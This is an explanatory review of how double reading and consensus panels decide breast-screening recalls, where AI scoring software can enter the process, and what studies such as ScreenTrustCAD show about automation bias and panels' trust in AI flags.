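# Human authority over final decisions when AI supports clinical consensus review

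## How consensus review works and where AI can enter it

In clinical consensus review, two or more specialists assess the same scan, X-ray or tissue sample and settle their disagreements before a result goes to the patient. Breast screening programmes in much of Europe work this way, and so do some panels of pathologists who judge biopsies in drug trials. Some of these reviews now use artificial intelligence (AI), which here mostly means software that scores an image for signs of disease. It may advise a reader, replace one, or determine which cases get a second look. The rules usually still name a person as the decision-maker, but whether that person actually decides depends on workflow details that can look merely administrative.

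Researchers have measured those details most thoroughly in breast screening, so it helps to start by following a single mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) through the process.

### From two readings to one decision

When a 57-year-old woman in England attends a routine breast screening appointment, a mammographer takes the images and notes any symptom she mentions. The images go onto a reading list. A first reader, either a doctor or a specially trained radiographer, compares them with her earlier mammograms and enters an opinion in the national computer system. The opinion is either that the images look normal or that she should be recalled, which means called back to an assessment clinic for further tests. Most women who go to the clinic do not have cancer.

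A second reader then assesses the same images. The NHS Breast Screening Programme (2024) makes this double reading mandatory in its guidance for image reading, but leaves open whether the second reader may know the first reader's opinion. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) describes a "blind" option that a centre can switch on, so that the software shows the word "Entered" in place of the first opinion.

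If both readers call the images normal, the case closes and the woman gets a letter. If both want her back, some centres book her into the clinic and others have colleagues review the images first. If the readers disagree, someone has to make the final decision, a step called arbitration. The result should reach her within two weeks of her appointment.

English centres arbitrate in two ways. Of the 46 in the trial that Cooper and colleagues drew on, 13 sent disputed cases to a third reader and 33 held a consensus discussion, a meeting of two or more readers who decide together. A third reader decides alone, and the two original readers have no further say. In a meeting, the members have to reach a result they can all support, even if some would have preferred another. In *Review of the evidence on the use of arbitration or consensus*, Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues (2017) found that authors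 used "arbitration" and "consensus" interchangeably. Here, "arbitration" means the deciding step, whoever takes it, and "consensus discussion" means the meeting.

Meetings also differ in who attends and how they reach decisions. In Norway the two original readers meet, and they consult a third only if they cannot agree. Hackney and colleagues describe a Dutch arrangement in which the two readers settled 45% of their disagreements by discussion and a panel decided the rest. One panel member's vote was enough to recall the woman. They also record an older Norwegian rule that if a reader had given a breast a score of 3 or more out of 5, the meeting could not dismiss the case without that reader's agreement. Rules like these let a reader who saw something argue for it. Software that takes a reader's place can't do this. It provides a score and perhaps a mark on the image, and someone at the meeting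 has to decide whether to argue for its finding.

Nobody knows whether a third reader or a panel is better. Hackney and colleagues reviewed 26 studies and found none that compared the two directly. They also found no evidence that panels miss fewer cancers, as some units believe. One confident member can dominate a panel, and members shift towards what they think the others want to hear. One research group did not let its readers discuss disputed cases, so that no reader could overrule another.

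### Why some centres review every recall

Some centres arbitrate only disagreements, so a decision that both readers agree on is final. Others review every recall, usually to reduce the number of healthy women they call back. The NHS guidance strongly advises services whose recall rates exceed the programme standard to arbitrate all recalls, including those on which both readers agree, until the rate comes down. This takes meeting time, but the guidance expects it to reduce the number of clinic appointments.

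Norway uses consensus review throughout its breast screening programme. Each of two radiologists scores each breast from 1 to 5, and even a 2 ("probably benign") from either is enough to send the case to consensus. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) covers 487,118 women screened under this system. Its counts imply that both radiologists flagged about 14,200 of them and that the consensus discussion dismissed about 3,200 of those, or 23%. Agreement between two radiologists is evidently not conclusive, at least when "probably benign" counts as a flag.

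Clinics for women who already have symptoms sometimes do the same. In *Arbitration/consensus meeting, is it worth it?*, Frost, Dalgleish and colleagues audited a unit in Bath that takes both agreed and disputed recalls to a weekly meeting. Over 18 months the meeting discussed 395 patients. It recalled 212, of whom 51 had cancer, and sent the other 183 away without further assessment. The audit doesn't settle whether reviewing agreed recalls is safe, and the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) noted that published articles on consensus after two positive readings were missing.

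### Measuring the result

Cooper and colleagues supply figures for a worked example. They followed 382,490 women whose second reader was blinded and counted the cancers that came to light in the three years after the screen. Scaled down to 10,000 women, the outcome after arbitration looks like this:

| | Recalled | Not recalled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 89 | 19 | 108 |
| No cancer | 307 | 9,585 | 9,892 |
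| Total | 396 | 9,604 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases called positive, here 89 of 108 (82%). Specificity is the share of healthy cases called negative, here 9,585 of 9,892 (97%). Positive predictive value is the share of positive calls that turn out to be disease, here 89 of 396 recalls (22%). The 19 women in the top row who were not recalled have interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due.

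These numbers depend on the operating point, which is how suspicious an image has to look before somebody acts on it. If the readers lowered it and recalled 65 more women, five of whom had cancer (invented figures), sensitivity would rise to 87%, specificity would slip to 96.3% and positive predictive value would fall to 20%. Human readers form their operating points by habit, through training and feedback, whereas someone has to set an AI system's as a number, and that choice shapes thousands of decisions before the readers start work.

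The table also shows that a panel seeing only flagged cases can move women from the left-hand column to the right, but never from right to left. According to the NHS guidance, an arbitrator can raise the specificity of the reading but not its sensitivity.

### What a second reader and a panel add

In *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2018) measured the separate effects of the second reader and arbitration, using a year of routine records for 805,206 women at 33 English centres. The first reader wanted to recall 4.76% of the women, and recalling everyone flagged by either reader would have raised the rate to 6.19%. Arbitration of the disagreements lowered it from 6.19% to 4.08%, below the first reader's own rate, and spared nearly 17,000 women a visit to the clinic. Screening detected 7,055 cancers, of which 627 (8.9%) had been flagged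 only by the second reader. The second reader therefore found more cancers and arbitration reduced false alarms, so the combination detected more cancers than the first reader alone while recalling fewer women.

The comparison with single reading is hypothetical, since a reader who knew that nobody else would check the images might read differently. The 7,055 cancers are only those that screening found, so they exclude any that one reader flagged and arbitration then dismissed. The extra cancers that the second reader found were also smaller on average (14.2 mm against 16.7 mm for invasive tumours), and more of them were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts. Finding these early may help the woman, or it may lead to treatment for a condition that would never have harmed her.

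The Dutch study *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* shows the effect of a second reader without a panel. Across 99,013 screens, the second reader recalled another 612 women, raising the recall rate from 3.0% to 3.6%. These recalls found 82 more cancers, and the other 530 were false alarms.

A review of 187,333 screening mammograms at a Dublin centre between 2010 and 2014, led by the radiologist Nuala Healy, shows what a consensus panel can contribute. Two radiologists read each examination independently. According to AuntMinnie's *Should U.S. radiologists double read mammograms?*, they disagreed on 1.3% of the examinations, which then went to a biweekly panel of three to five radiologists, some of whom might already have read the images. The panel recalled 40% of the disputed cases and returned the rest to routine screening. Radiology Business' *More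 proof that US radiologists must abandon the ‘single-reader paradigm’* reports that the panel discussed 2,565 women and that 108 cancers were found among those recalled, 9.4% of all the cancers diagnosed. Of 1,285 women who came back for a later screen, 12 had a cancer at the spot the panel had discussed, and Health Imaging reports eight interval cancers after consensus over the five years. These numbers are low, but they come from one centre with poor records of interval cancers.

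The larger Norwegian data are less reassuring. Of 911 interval cancers, 117 were in women whose case a consensus discussion had dismissed. The odds of an interval cancer were 2.4 times as high for dismissed women as for women whom both readers had passed. Not every one of these dismissals was an error, since the later cancer may have grown elsewhere, even in the other breast. Still, the readers' original suspicion clearly carried information that the meeting discarded. This problem is more acute when the suspicion comes from software.

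The evidence for double reading is decent but not overwhelming. The European Commission's expert group pooled three older studies and estimated sensitivity at 83% with double reading and 75% with one reader. Its estimates showed either more or fewer false positives with double reading, depending on which studies it included. Ten members voted that the benefits were small, and nine that they were moderate. The group conditionally recommends double reading.

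### Five positions for AI

In its most limited role, AI marks suspicious areas or displays a score during reading, and the reader takes this into account or ignores it. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, cites an experiment in which 61 readers assessed 360 prostate scans. With AI assistance, their sensitivity for significant cancer rose from 94.3% to 96.8%, and their specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%. For mammograms, the European Commission's recommendations as of November 2024 suggest adding AI support to double reading, but suggest against replacing the two readers with one supported by AI. The Commission rates the evidence for both recommendations as very low certainty.

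AI can also serve as one of the two independent readers. Its opinion then counts the same as a colleague's. Agreement closes the case or triggers a recall, and disagreement sends it to arbitration. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* describes a more cautious version, in which the AI counts as second reader only if it agrees with the first human reader. Otherwise a second human reads the images and the usual process resumes. In a simulation cited in the 2026 review, this version removed up to 87% of second human readings.

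The effect of adding AI to double reading depends on which reader it replaces and how disagreements are settled. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* simulated AI in different roles using 249,402 past Danish mammograms. Replacing the first reader left accuracy roughly unchanged and sent somewhat more cases to arbitration, while replacing the second reader lowered sensitivity by 1.58%. Because these were simulations, no panel discussed the additional disputed cases. In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, studies with AI as an independent reader reported changes in recall ranging from a 20% fall to a 90% rise, depending partly on the arbitration rule and partly on how often the software and humans disagreed.

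AI can serve as an additional reader after two people have read the mammogram as usual and decided not to recall the woman. If the software flags the case, people review it again, as in the GEMINI study, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. This removes the limit on what arbitration can do, because the panel can now recall women whom both readers had passed. One programme cited in the 2026 review found between 0.7 and 1.6 extra cancers per 1,000 women this way, with few additional recalls. However, people have more images to review, and most of them are normal.

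AI can also act as a sorter at the start of the process, scoring each examination before anyone reads it. The score determines how many people will read the examination. AuntMinnieEurope's *Italy issues guidelines on how to use breast AI* reports that new Italian guidelines call for AI to decide which mammograms get one radiologist and which get two. Some designs go further and let the software close low-scoring cases without a human reader.

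Finally, AI can enter at arbitration itself, either to help the people deciding or to replace them. *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* tested what would happen if software re-judged 2,257 examinations that human readers had already recalled. The software scored each suspicious spot from 0 to 95. With a cutoff of 1, near the bottom of the scale, it would have prevented 30% of the false-positive recalls, but sensitivity would have fallen from 96.7% to 91.1%, a loss of about 17 of the study's 305 malignant spots. A higher cutoff could only have increased both the false-positive recalls prevented and the malignant spots missed. Hackney and colleagues describe an earlier attempt to use detection software as the arbitrator, which failed because the program raised too many false prompts.

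Which of the five positions serves screening best is still an open question. A British trial with 700,000 women at 30 sites is looking for the answer, according to ESMO Daily Reporter's *Will AI reshape breast cancer screening?*

### Telling support from decision-making

In most of these arrangements a person holds formal authority, meaning the rules name that person as the decision-maker. To have effective authority, the person also needs the information, time, skill and power to reach a different decision from the one the AI suggests.

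A reader can have formal authority over a decision without judging the case independently, even when no software is involved. Cooper and colleagues compared second readers who could see the first reader's opinion with second readers who could not. When the first reader had recalled a woman at her first screen, the second reader also recalled her 69.8% of the time if blinded and 74.7% of the time if not. When the first reader had passed her, blinding made no difference. The study was observational and the centres may have differed in other ways, but the most likely explanation is that some second readers went along with a colleague, though all of them had the same formal authority. Where agreed recalls skip arbitration, going along also keeps the case from the panel that might have corrected the decision.

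When AI takes the colleague's place, this is called automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice, or the absence of a flag, when other evidence should lead to a different decision. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* tested for it among second readers who knew whether a person or a program had read first. The opposite error is under-reliance, rejecting AI advice that is correct. A panel that dismisses every AI flag keeps its independence but may fail to recall women who have cancer.

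Four questions are useful for judging where effective authority lies in a given workflow. They serve only to compare cases that otherwise have little in common, and they do not come from any law, guideline or trial. They concern who decides, not whether the decisions are good; a sorter that closes cases alone could be more accurate than two tired readers.

1. Does a person examine the case before it closes? Under ordinary double reading the answer is always yes, twice over. It stays yes when AI replaces one reader, though a single person may now be the only one to look at most of the images. With a sorter that closes low-scoring cases it is no, and whoever chose the threshold has made the decision in bulk.

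2. Did that person form a view before seeing the AI output? A first reader with no access to the software's opinion did. A reader whose screen already shows a marked region did not, and neither did an arbitrator who meets the images and the AI flag together. That doesn't make the eventual judgement wrong, but it does make it hard to tell an independent agreement from a borrowed one.

3. Could that person realistically decide otherwise? The NHS expects its arbitrators to read at least 5,000 cases a year, to work in the assessment clinic and ideally to have two years' experience in screening. Those are conditions for being able to disagree with good reason. Time is another. Cooper and colleagues remark that a blinded second reader could still look up the first opinion in the paper notes, but that in high-volume screening this would be rare. A reader too busy to turn over a sheet of paper is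 also unlikely to reconstruct why a program scored an image as it did.

4. What happens if nobody acts? Every workflow has a default. When AI is an additional reader and nobody gets round to reviewing its flag, the human decision not to recall stands. When the program fills the second seat and agrees with the first reader that the images are normal, the letter goes out unless someone intervenes, and nobody has a reason to. The same panel, with the same formal authority, can therefore hold a good deal of control in one arrangement and very little in another, because it can only decide the cases that reach it.

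## How wrong AI advice changes the decisions of readers and panels

A panel sees only the cases its readers send it. Wrong AI advice can therefore change the panel's decisions without misleading anyone on it, if the advice leads a reader to pass an image he or she would otherwise have flagged. Most experiments have studied the reader's decision. Researchers choose advice that is wrong, show it to clinicians, and compare their answers with answers given without AI or with correct advice. A study in Stockholm also included the panel, running two readings and a consensus discussion once without AI and once with it.

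### What one reader does with wrong advice

*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (Radiological Society of North America, 2023) describes an often-cited experiment led by Thomas Dratsch of University Hospital Cologne. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast findings. For each mammogram, the researchers supplied a suggested category that appeared to come from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

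*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced readers chose the correct category 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

These figures probably overstate what would happen in a clinic. Systems in clinical use are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and no patient's care depended on the answers in the experiment. The experiment also compared mammograms that had right advice with different ones that had wrong advice, so the gap includes any benefit from the right advice. Wrong advice from people can have a similar effect. In an experiment Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy about equally whether it came from "an AI" or "a human expert". This fits the English screening data, in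 which some second readers seem to have deferred to a colleague.

In a smaller experiment with subtler errors, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the investigators shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* reports that readers followed the altered advice in around a third of cases in a Milan study that appears to be the same one.

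Missing a cancer seems to be a more dangerous software error than showing a wrong category, because the reader sees nothing on the screen to disagree with. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 cases without AI, then the same cases six weeks later with a commercial AI program, while cameras tracked their eyes. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the program missed and 14 healthy women in whom it marked something suspicious. On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, which means a typical reader found five or six of them instead of ten.

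The readers' median specificity on the 14 healthy women rose from 21% to 39% with AI, even though the AI's marks were wrong. Readers evidently dismissed many of the false marks, and low scores may have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces an example in which the program put three marks on a normal mammogram, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked that case without AI, and two did so with it.

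The eye-tracking data offer a partial explanation for the missed cancers. Readers fixated 0.47 times a second on these cases without AI and 0.44 times with it. The researchers, quoted in Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), take this to mean that readers searched less and paused less where the AI had failed to highlight the right area. But such a small difference can hardly account for a fall of 32 percentage points by itself. Some readers may have looked straight at the abnormality and decided it was harmless.

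Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) proposed both mechanisms two decades earlier in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, after testing an older computer-aided detection (CAD) program. Twenty readers used the program's prompts, and 19 others read the same images without them. On cancers the program had left unmarked, the readers with prompts made the right decision 21% of the time, compared with 46% for those without. Alberdi and colleagues thought that some readers stopped searching too soon when no prompt appeared, while others had probably noticed something but dismissed it because there was no prompt. However, the researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random. The readers without prompts may simply have been the stronger group, since they also did somewhat better on cancers the program had marked correctly (90% against 81%).

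Two studies from 2026 used working AI models, so any wrong advice came from the models' own errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, and again two weeks later with an AI estimate in view. One common genetic test needs at least 25% tumour cells, so an estimate on the wrong side of that threshold can lead to a misleading result.

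With AI, the estimates were closer to the truth on average, but participants followed the AI to the wrong side of the 25% line more often than to the correct side. In 38 of the 560 assisted assessments, a participant who had been on the correct side followed a wrong AI estimate to the wrong side. In 29, a participant followed a correct AI estimate from the wrong side to the correct side. The 38 cases give the study's headline automation bias rate of 7%, which understates how persuasive the wrong advice was because the 560 assessments include all those in which the AI was right.

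Half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The countdown made these harmful reversals larger but not more frequent (19 with it and 19 without). The final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues also modelled each final estimate as a weighted sum of the specialist's first estimate and the AI's. Overall, the weights were 0.55 for the specialist and 0.44 for the AI, so the AI counted for nearly as much as the specialist. With the countdown, they were 0.50 for the specialist and 0.48 for the AI.

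In a study of hoarse patients, *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (Hou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 32 ear, nose and throat clinicians listened to voice recordings and chose among six disorders and a healthy voice. One to two weeks later, they saw their first answers again next to the AI's. Overall accuracy rose from 49.8% to 56.8%. It rose by 14.7 points where the AI was right and fell by 8.7 points where the AI was wrong. Clinicians switched to the AI's answer in 24 of the 102 assessments where they had first been right and the AI was wrong. They changed only 5.1% of their correct answers when the AI agreed with them, so ordinary second thoughts explain little of this switching.

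The same clinicians also rejected a lot of correct advice. When they and the AI disagreed, they adopted its answer in 39% of assessments where it was right and 30% where it was wrong, so they were not very good at distinguishing correct advice from incorrect advice. The AI alone was right for 71% of the patients, well above the clinicians' accuracy with its help. Automation bias and under-reliance can evidently occur in the same group of people.

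If clinicians can't tell good advice from bad, the benefit depends mainly on how often the advice is good. If correct advice always gained them 14.7 points and wrong advice always lost them 8.7, the AI would have to be right about 37% of the time for them to break even, because 0.37 × 14.7 roughly equals 0.63 × 8.7. It was right in 67% of the assessments, so the clinicians did better overall with the advice.

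### Does experience protect?

The NHS wants experienced readers as arbitrators, and experience seems to help against errors that a reader can see. In the Dratsch experiment, wrong suggestions reduced accuracy to 24.8% among moderately experienced readers, not far above the novices, and to 45.5% among the very experienced, of whom there were only five. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans on which software had marked aneurysms that weren't there. Inexperienced readers rated the scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with the false marks. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times.

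The pathology study found a similar pattern. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), reliance averaged about 0.5 and fell by 0.06 with each step up across four experience bands. Hou and colleagues found no clear difference between more and less experienced clinicians. Accuracy with AI rose by 13.3 points among trainees and 3.3 among chief physicians, but these are net gains, so they don't show whether senior clinicians resisted bad advice or just ignored more advice, good and bad.

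The readers in the eye-tracking study were experienced, but they still lost almost half of their sensitivity on cancers that the AI missed. In an editorial on that study, reported by Hall, the radiologist Paola Clauser also noted that readers judged the AI's false marks well but showed automation bias when it missed cancers. Sánchez describes a trial in which deliberately wrong suggestions made physicians' reasoning less accurate, even though all 44 had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the course helped.

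An older finding suggests that computer prompts may harm the decisions of the best readers most. In *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) re-analysed a trial in which 50 readers judged 180 mammograms both with and without computer prompts, in random order. The original analysis had found no significant average effect. Povyakalo and colleagues ranked the readers by how well they told cancers from normal cases unaided, using sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. This score is 0 for a reader who recalls women at random and 1 for a perfect reader.

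Among the six readers who scored 0.65 or more, prompts lowered sensitivity on the 15 hardest cancers by 14.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7), from 40% without prompts. The other 44 readers gained 1.6 points on the 45 easier cancers. One plausible reason is that the program correctly marked about four in five of the easier cancers but only about a quarter of the hard ones, so prompts were often missing where a good reader's own judgement was most valuable.

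This evidence is thin, though. Povyakalo and colleagues set the boundary between the two groups after looking at the data. Readers chosen for their high unaided scores will also tend to score lower next time, with or without prompts. The researchers considered this effect and thought it unimportant, but it is hard to be sure with six readers and 15 cancers. The ranking also measured accuracy, not seniority. Experience offers some protection against advice that a reader can inspect and reject, but there is no good evidence that it helps when the AI fails to mark a cancer.

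### Double reading and consensus in Stockholm

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used 758 mammograms from routine screening at Karolinska University Hospital between 2010 and 2013. Half came from women diagnosed with breast cancer within two years, and half from women who stayed healthy. Two radiologists read each examination, the second without knowing the first's assessment. If either flagged it, two of the study's three radiologists discussed it to reach a consensus.

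They did all this without AI and, after a six-week break, again with a commercial program. In the second round, the readers and the people in the consensus discussion could see the program's scores and its marks on the images. Scores ran from 0 to 100, and 40 or more counted as positive. That threshold was chosen in earlier work to match the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening.

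The table shows how many of the 379 women with cancer and the 379 healthy women were flagged and recalled. The first column gives the hospital's original decisions on the same images.

| | Routine screening | Study without AI | Study with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer, flagged | 241 | 318 | 295 | 261 |
| Women with cancer, recalled after consensus | 232 | 307 | 284 | – |
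| Healthy women, flagged | 17 | 126 | 57 | 15 |
| Healthy women, recalled after consensus | 6 | 124 | 53 | – |

With AI, sensitivity after the consensus discussion fell from 81% to 75% and specificity rose from 67% to 86%. The radiologists lost 39 cancers that they had recalled in the first session and gained 16 that they had missed, a net loss of 23. They also recalled 71 fewer healthy women. (Two fractions elsewhere in the paper are misprints. The abstract gives the routine specificity as 323 of 379, where 373 is correct, and the text has the program flagging 352 examinations instead of 276.)

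The two readings together took an average of 21 seconds without AI and 13 with it. These times exclude describing the findings, and the radiologists had no earlier mammograms for comparison. AI doesn't always speed up reading. In the eye-tracking study, median reading time was 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more.

The consensus discussion contributed almost nothing to the net loss. Before the discussion, 318 cancers had been flagged by at least one reader without AI and 295 with it, a difference of 23. In each session, 11 of the flagged cancers were then dismissed during discussion.

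The totals were equal, but the panel's decisions were somewhat inconsistent between sessions. With AI, readers newly flagged at most five cancers, yet the final decisions gained 16. If the paper's counts of changed readings are complete, the other 11 must be the cancers that the panel dismissed in the first session. The panel would then have recalled all 11 in the second session and dismissed 11 different ones. The AI's marks may have changed the panel's decisions, or a second look may have.

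Readers changed 168 individual readings from positive to negative and six from negative to positive. The woman had cancer in 57 of the 168. Readers mostly dropped findings they had rated only mildly suspicious. At the lowest positive rating, the first reader dropped 30% and the second 48%, but they dropped very few at higher ratings. They also rarely changed a positive reading to negative when the examination showed three or more different signs of cancer.

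Readers gave up architectural distortions, where the breast tissue looks pulled out of its normal pattern, more readily than most other findings (29% for the first reader and 17% for the second). The figures were 23% and 19% for asymmetries, and 8% for both readers for calcifications, which are small mineral deposits. Readers were usually right to give up a distortion (36 of 46 readings concerned healthy women) but usually wrong to give up calcifications (12 of 17 concerned women with cancer). Overall, they wrongly gave up about 5% of the distortions they had flagged and about 6% of the calcifications. These counts don't support the statement by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues that erroneous AI information more often led readers to drop subtle signs such as distortions.

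### Two kinds of automation bias

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish two ways AI can sway a reader. It can shift the reader's operating point towards its own, so missed cancers and false alarms change in opposite directions. Or the reader can accept the AI's individual errors, which can increase both.

With AI, the Stockholm readers seem mostly to have shifted their operating point, meaning how readily they flagged women. They flagged far more women than the program did when they worked without it. When they used it, their sensitivity moved about 40% of the way towards the program's, and their specificity moved 62% of the way. If they had also been adopting the program's individual errors, some new false alarms should have appeared, but only one of the six changes to positive concerned a healthy woman. This is weak evidence, because the program flagged only 15 healthy women and the readers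 may already have flagged most of them unaided.

The laryngeal study is a clearer case of accepting the AI's individual errors. Its seven categories do not form a single scale, so a general shift towards caution or leniency does not explain why participants changed 24 correct answers to the AI's wrong ones.

A shift in operating point can be useful. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues suggest that screening programmes might use it deliberately, to find more cancers in high-risk groups and avoid false alarms in low-risk ones. It could also make radiologists' decisions more alike, so that a woman's chance of recall depends less on who reads her images. But radiologists may never notice the shift. They still examine every image and can reject any score, even as they recall fewer women.

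Such a shift also weakens the independence that double reading relies on. The second reader in Stockholm did not know the first reader's opinion, but both saw the same AI score. If the program misses a cancer, both readers get the same false reassurance, and the case may never reach the panel.

### How far the results carry over

The fall from 81% to 75% does not predict what would happen in a screening service, because half of the women in the study had cancer, against about 1 in 100 in the English figures. Nobody told the radiologists this, but they seem to have sensed that cancer was common in the study. Without AI they had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 67%, whereas the original readers, who also had patient histories, had 61% and 98% on the same examinations. Readers who flag so many examinations will find fewer cancers and raise fewer false alarms if something moves their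 decisions closer to the program's.

In routine screening, by contrast, at least one of the two readers had flagged 64% of these cancers, with a specificity of 96%. The program alone flagged 69% with the same specificity. Readers swayed by the program could therefore find more cancers in everyday use, at least while its threshold stays the same.

The study is also small. Three radiologists did all the reading, and two of them are authors of the paper. It can't settle whether experience affects how readers respond to the AI's output, because it contradicts itself about the second reader, who gave up more findings after seeing that output. The methods section gives this reader fewer years in breast imaging than the other two, but a note to the results describes the same person as more experienced.

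In the Stockholm study, as in the eye-tracking, pathology and laryngeal studies, the session without AI always came first, so none of these studies can fully separate the effect of the AI from that of a second look. Learning is unlikely to explain the drop in flags in Stockholm, though, because radiologists who had worked out that the list contained many cancers should have flagged more women the second time.

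Wrong advice is also much rarer in practice than in tests where researchers include many errors. In RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms*, Gommers, a researcher on an experiment in which AI support improved detection, argues that the risk from wrong AI information is relatively low because AI can read mammograms as well as radiologists do. That is fair for mammograms overall, since nearly all come from healthy women, but it is less reassuring for women who have cancer. At its standard threshold, the AI program in Stockholm did not flag 118 of 379 cancers (31%), although some may not have been visible yet.

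Very little of this research measures how panels respond to wrong AI advice, because most experiments test only individual readers. Even the Stockholm study, which did use panels, reveals little about their discussions. Its panels were drawn from the same three radiologists who read the cases, so at least one member had always read the case already. The panels also did little of the usual work of dismissing false alarms. Without AI, they dismissed only 2 of 126, whereas the hospital's own consensus discussions had dismissed 11 of 17. The paper does not report what the members said to each other, or whether a member who had accepted the AI's view persuaded the other. These data therefore can't show whether discussion corrects wrong AI advice or helps it spread. Panels can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct AI flags, as happened in the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD.

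## ScreenTrustCAD: a consensus panel that trusted AI less than colleagues

ScreenTrustCAD took place at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm between April 2021 and June 2022, as part of ordinary screening. Two radiologists and an AI program each read every mammogram, and neither radiologist could see the other's assessment or the program's output. If any of the three flagged an examination, two radiologists held a consensus discussion and decided whether to recall the woman. Radiologists saw the program's output only at this discussion, whereas readers in the Stockholm experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues saw it while they were reading. The trial therefore shows fairly directly what a panel does with an AI flag when the human readers saw nothing wrong.

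### What the panel knew

All 11 of the hospital's breast radiologists, who had a median of 17 years' experience, took part (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). The two members of each consensus discussion were whoever was available, so they might not have read the case before.

The program was Insight MMG, made by Lunit. It scored each image for abnormality and flagged the examination if the highest score reached 53.4. The researchers had set that threshold in advance, using 6,625 older examinations. They chose the level at which the program and one radiologist together should find 2% more cancers than two radiologists.

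In the discussion, the panel had the mammograms, the woman's medical history and all of the AI's output, which included the overall score, an outline around each suspicious area and a score for that area. The panel had this information for every case, including those that only a radiologist had flagged. When only the AI had flagged an examination, the panel knew that two colleagues had already looked at the images and found nothing suspicious. The investigators had held a workshop on what the scores and outlines meant, and Dembrower, one of the 11 radiologists, trained the others on the job.

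### Recalls and cancers by reader

In 2025 Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues published *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, which breaks down the panel's decisions by who had flagged the case. It covers 54,991 women, of whom 5,489 went to consensus discussion. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's counts.

| Who flagged the examination | Examinations | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers as share of recalls | Cancers per 1,000 examinations flagged |
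|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% | 5 |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% | 10 |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25% | 97 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34.2% | 283 |

(The recalls add up to 1,353, although the paper gives a total of 1,348.)

The panel was about three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by one colleague as a woman flagged only by the AI. It was also more likely to recall a woman flagged by two colleagues than a woman flagged by one colleague and the AI. In both comparisons, recalled women were much more likely to have cancer if the AI had flagged them.

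One of them was a 55-year-old woman with an AI score of 73, whose images AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reproduces. Both radiologists had passed her mammogram, but she had a 9 mm invasive cancer that had spread to a lymph node. Another woman, aged 49, had an AI score of 54, barely over the threshold, and a 6 mm invasive cancer.

The original trial included 55,581 women, 590 more than this analysis. Subtracting one set of counts from the other shows that radiologists had flagged 501 of those 590 and that 34 had cancer. The excluded women may well have reported a lump, which gives a radiologist a reason to flag even a normal-looking image. Leaving them out shrinks the AI-only group only slightly, from 1,898 to 1,886.

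### From recalls back to flags

The 22% and 3.4% figures cover only the women the panel chose to recall. A fairer comparison of the flags themselves divides the cancers detected by all the examinations flagged. Flags from one radiologist led to 9 detected cancers in 1,858 examinations, or 4.8 per 1,000, while flags from the AI led to 19 in 1,886, or 10.1 per 1,000. By this measure, the AI's flags led to about twice as many detected cancers per examination flagged, rather than the roughly sixfold difference among recalled women.

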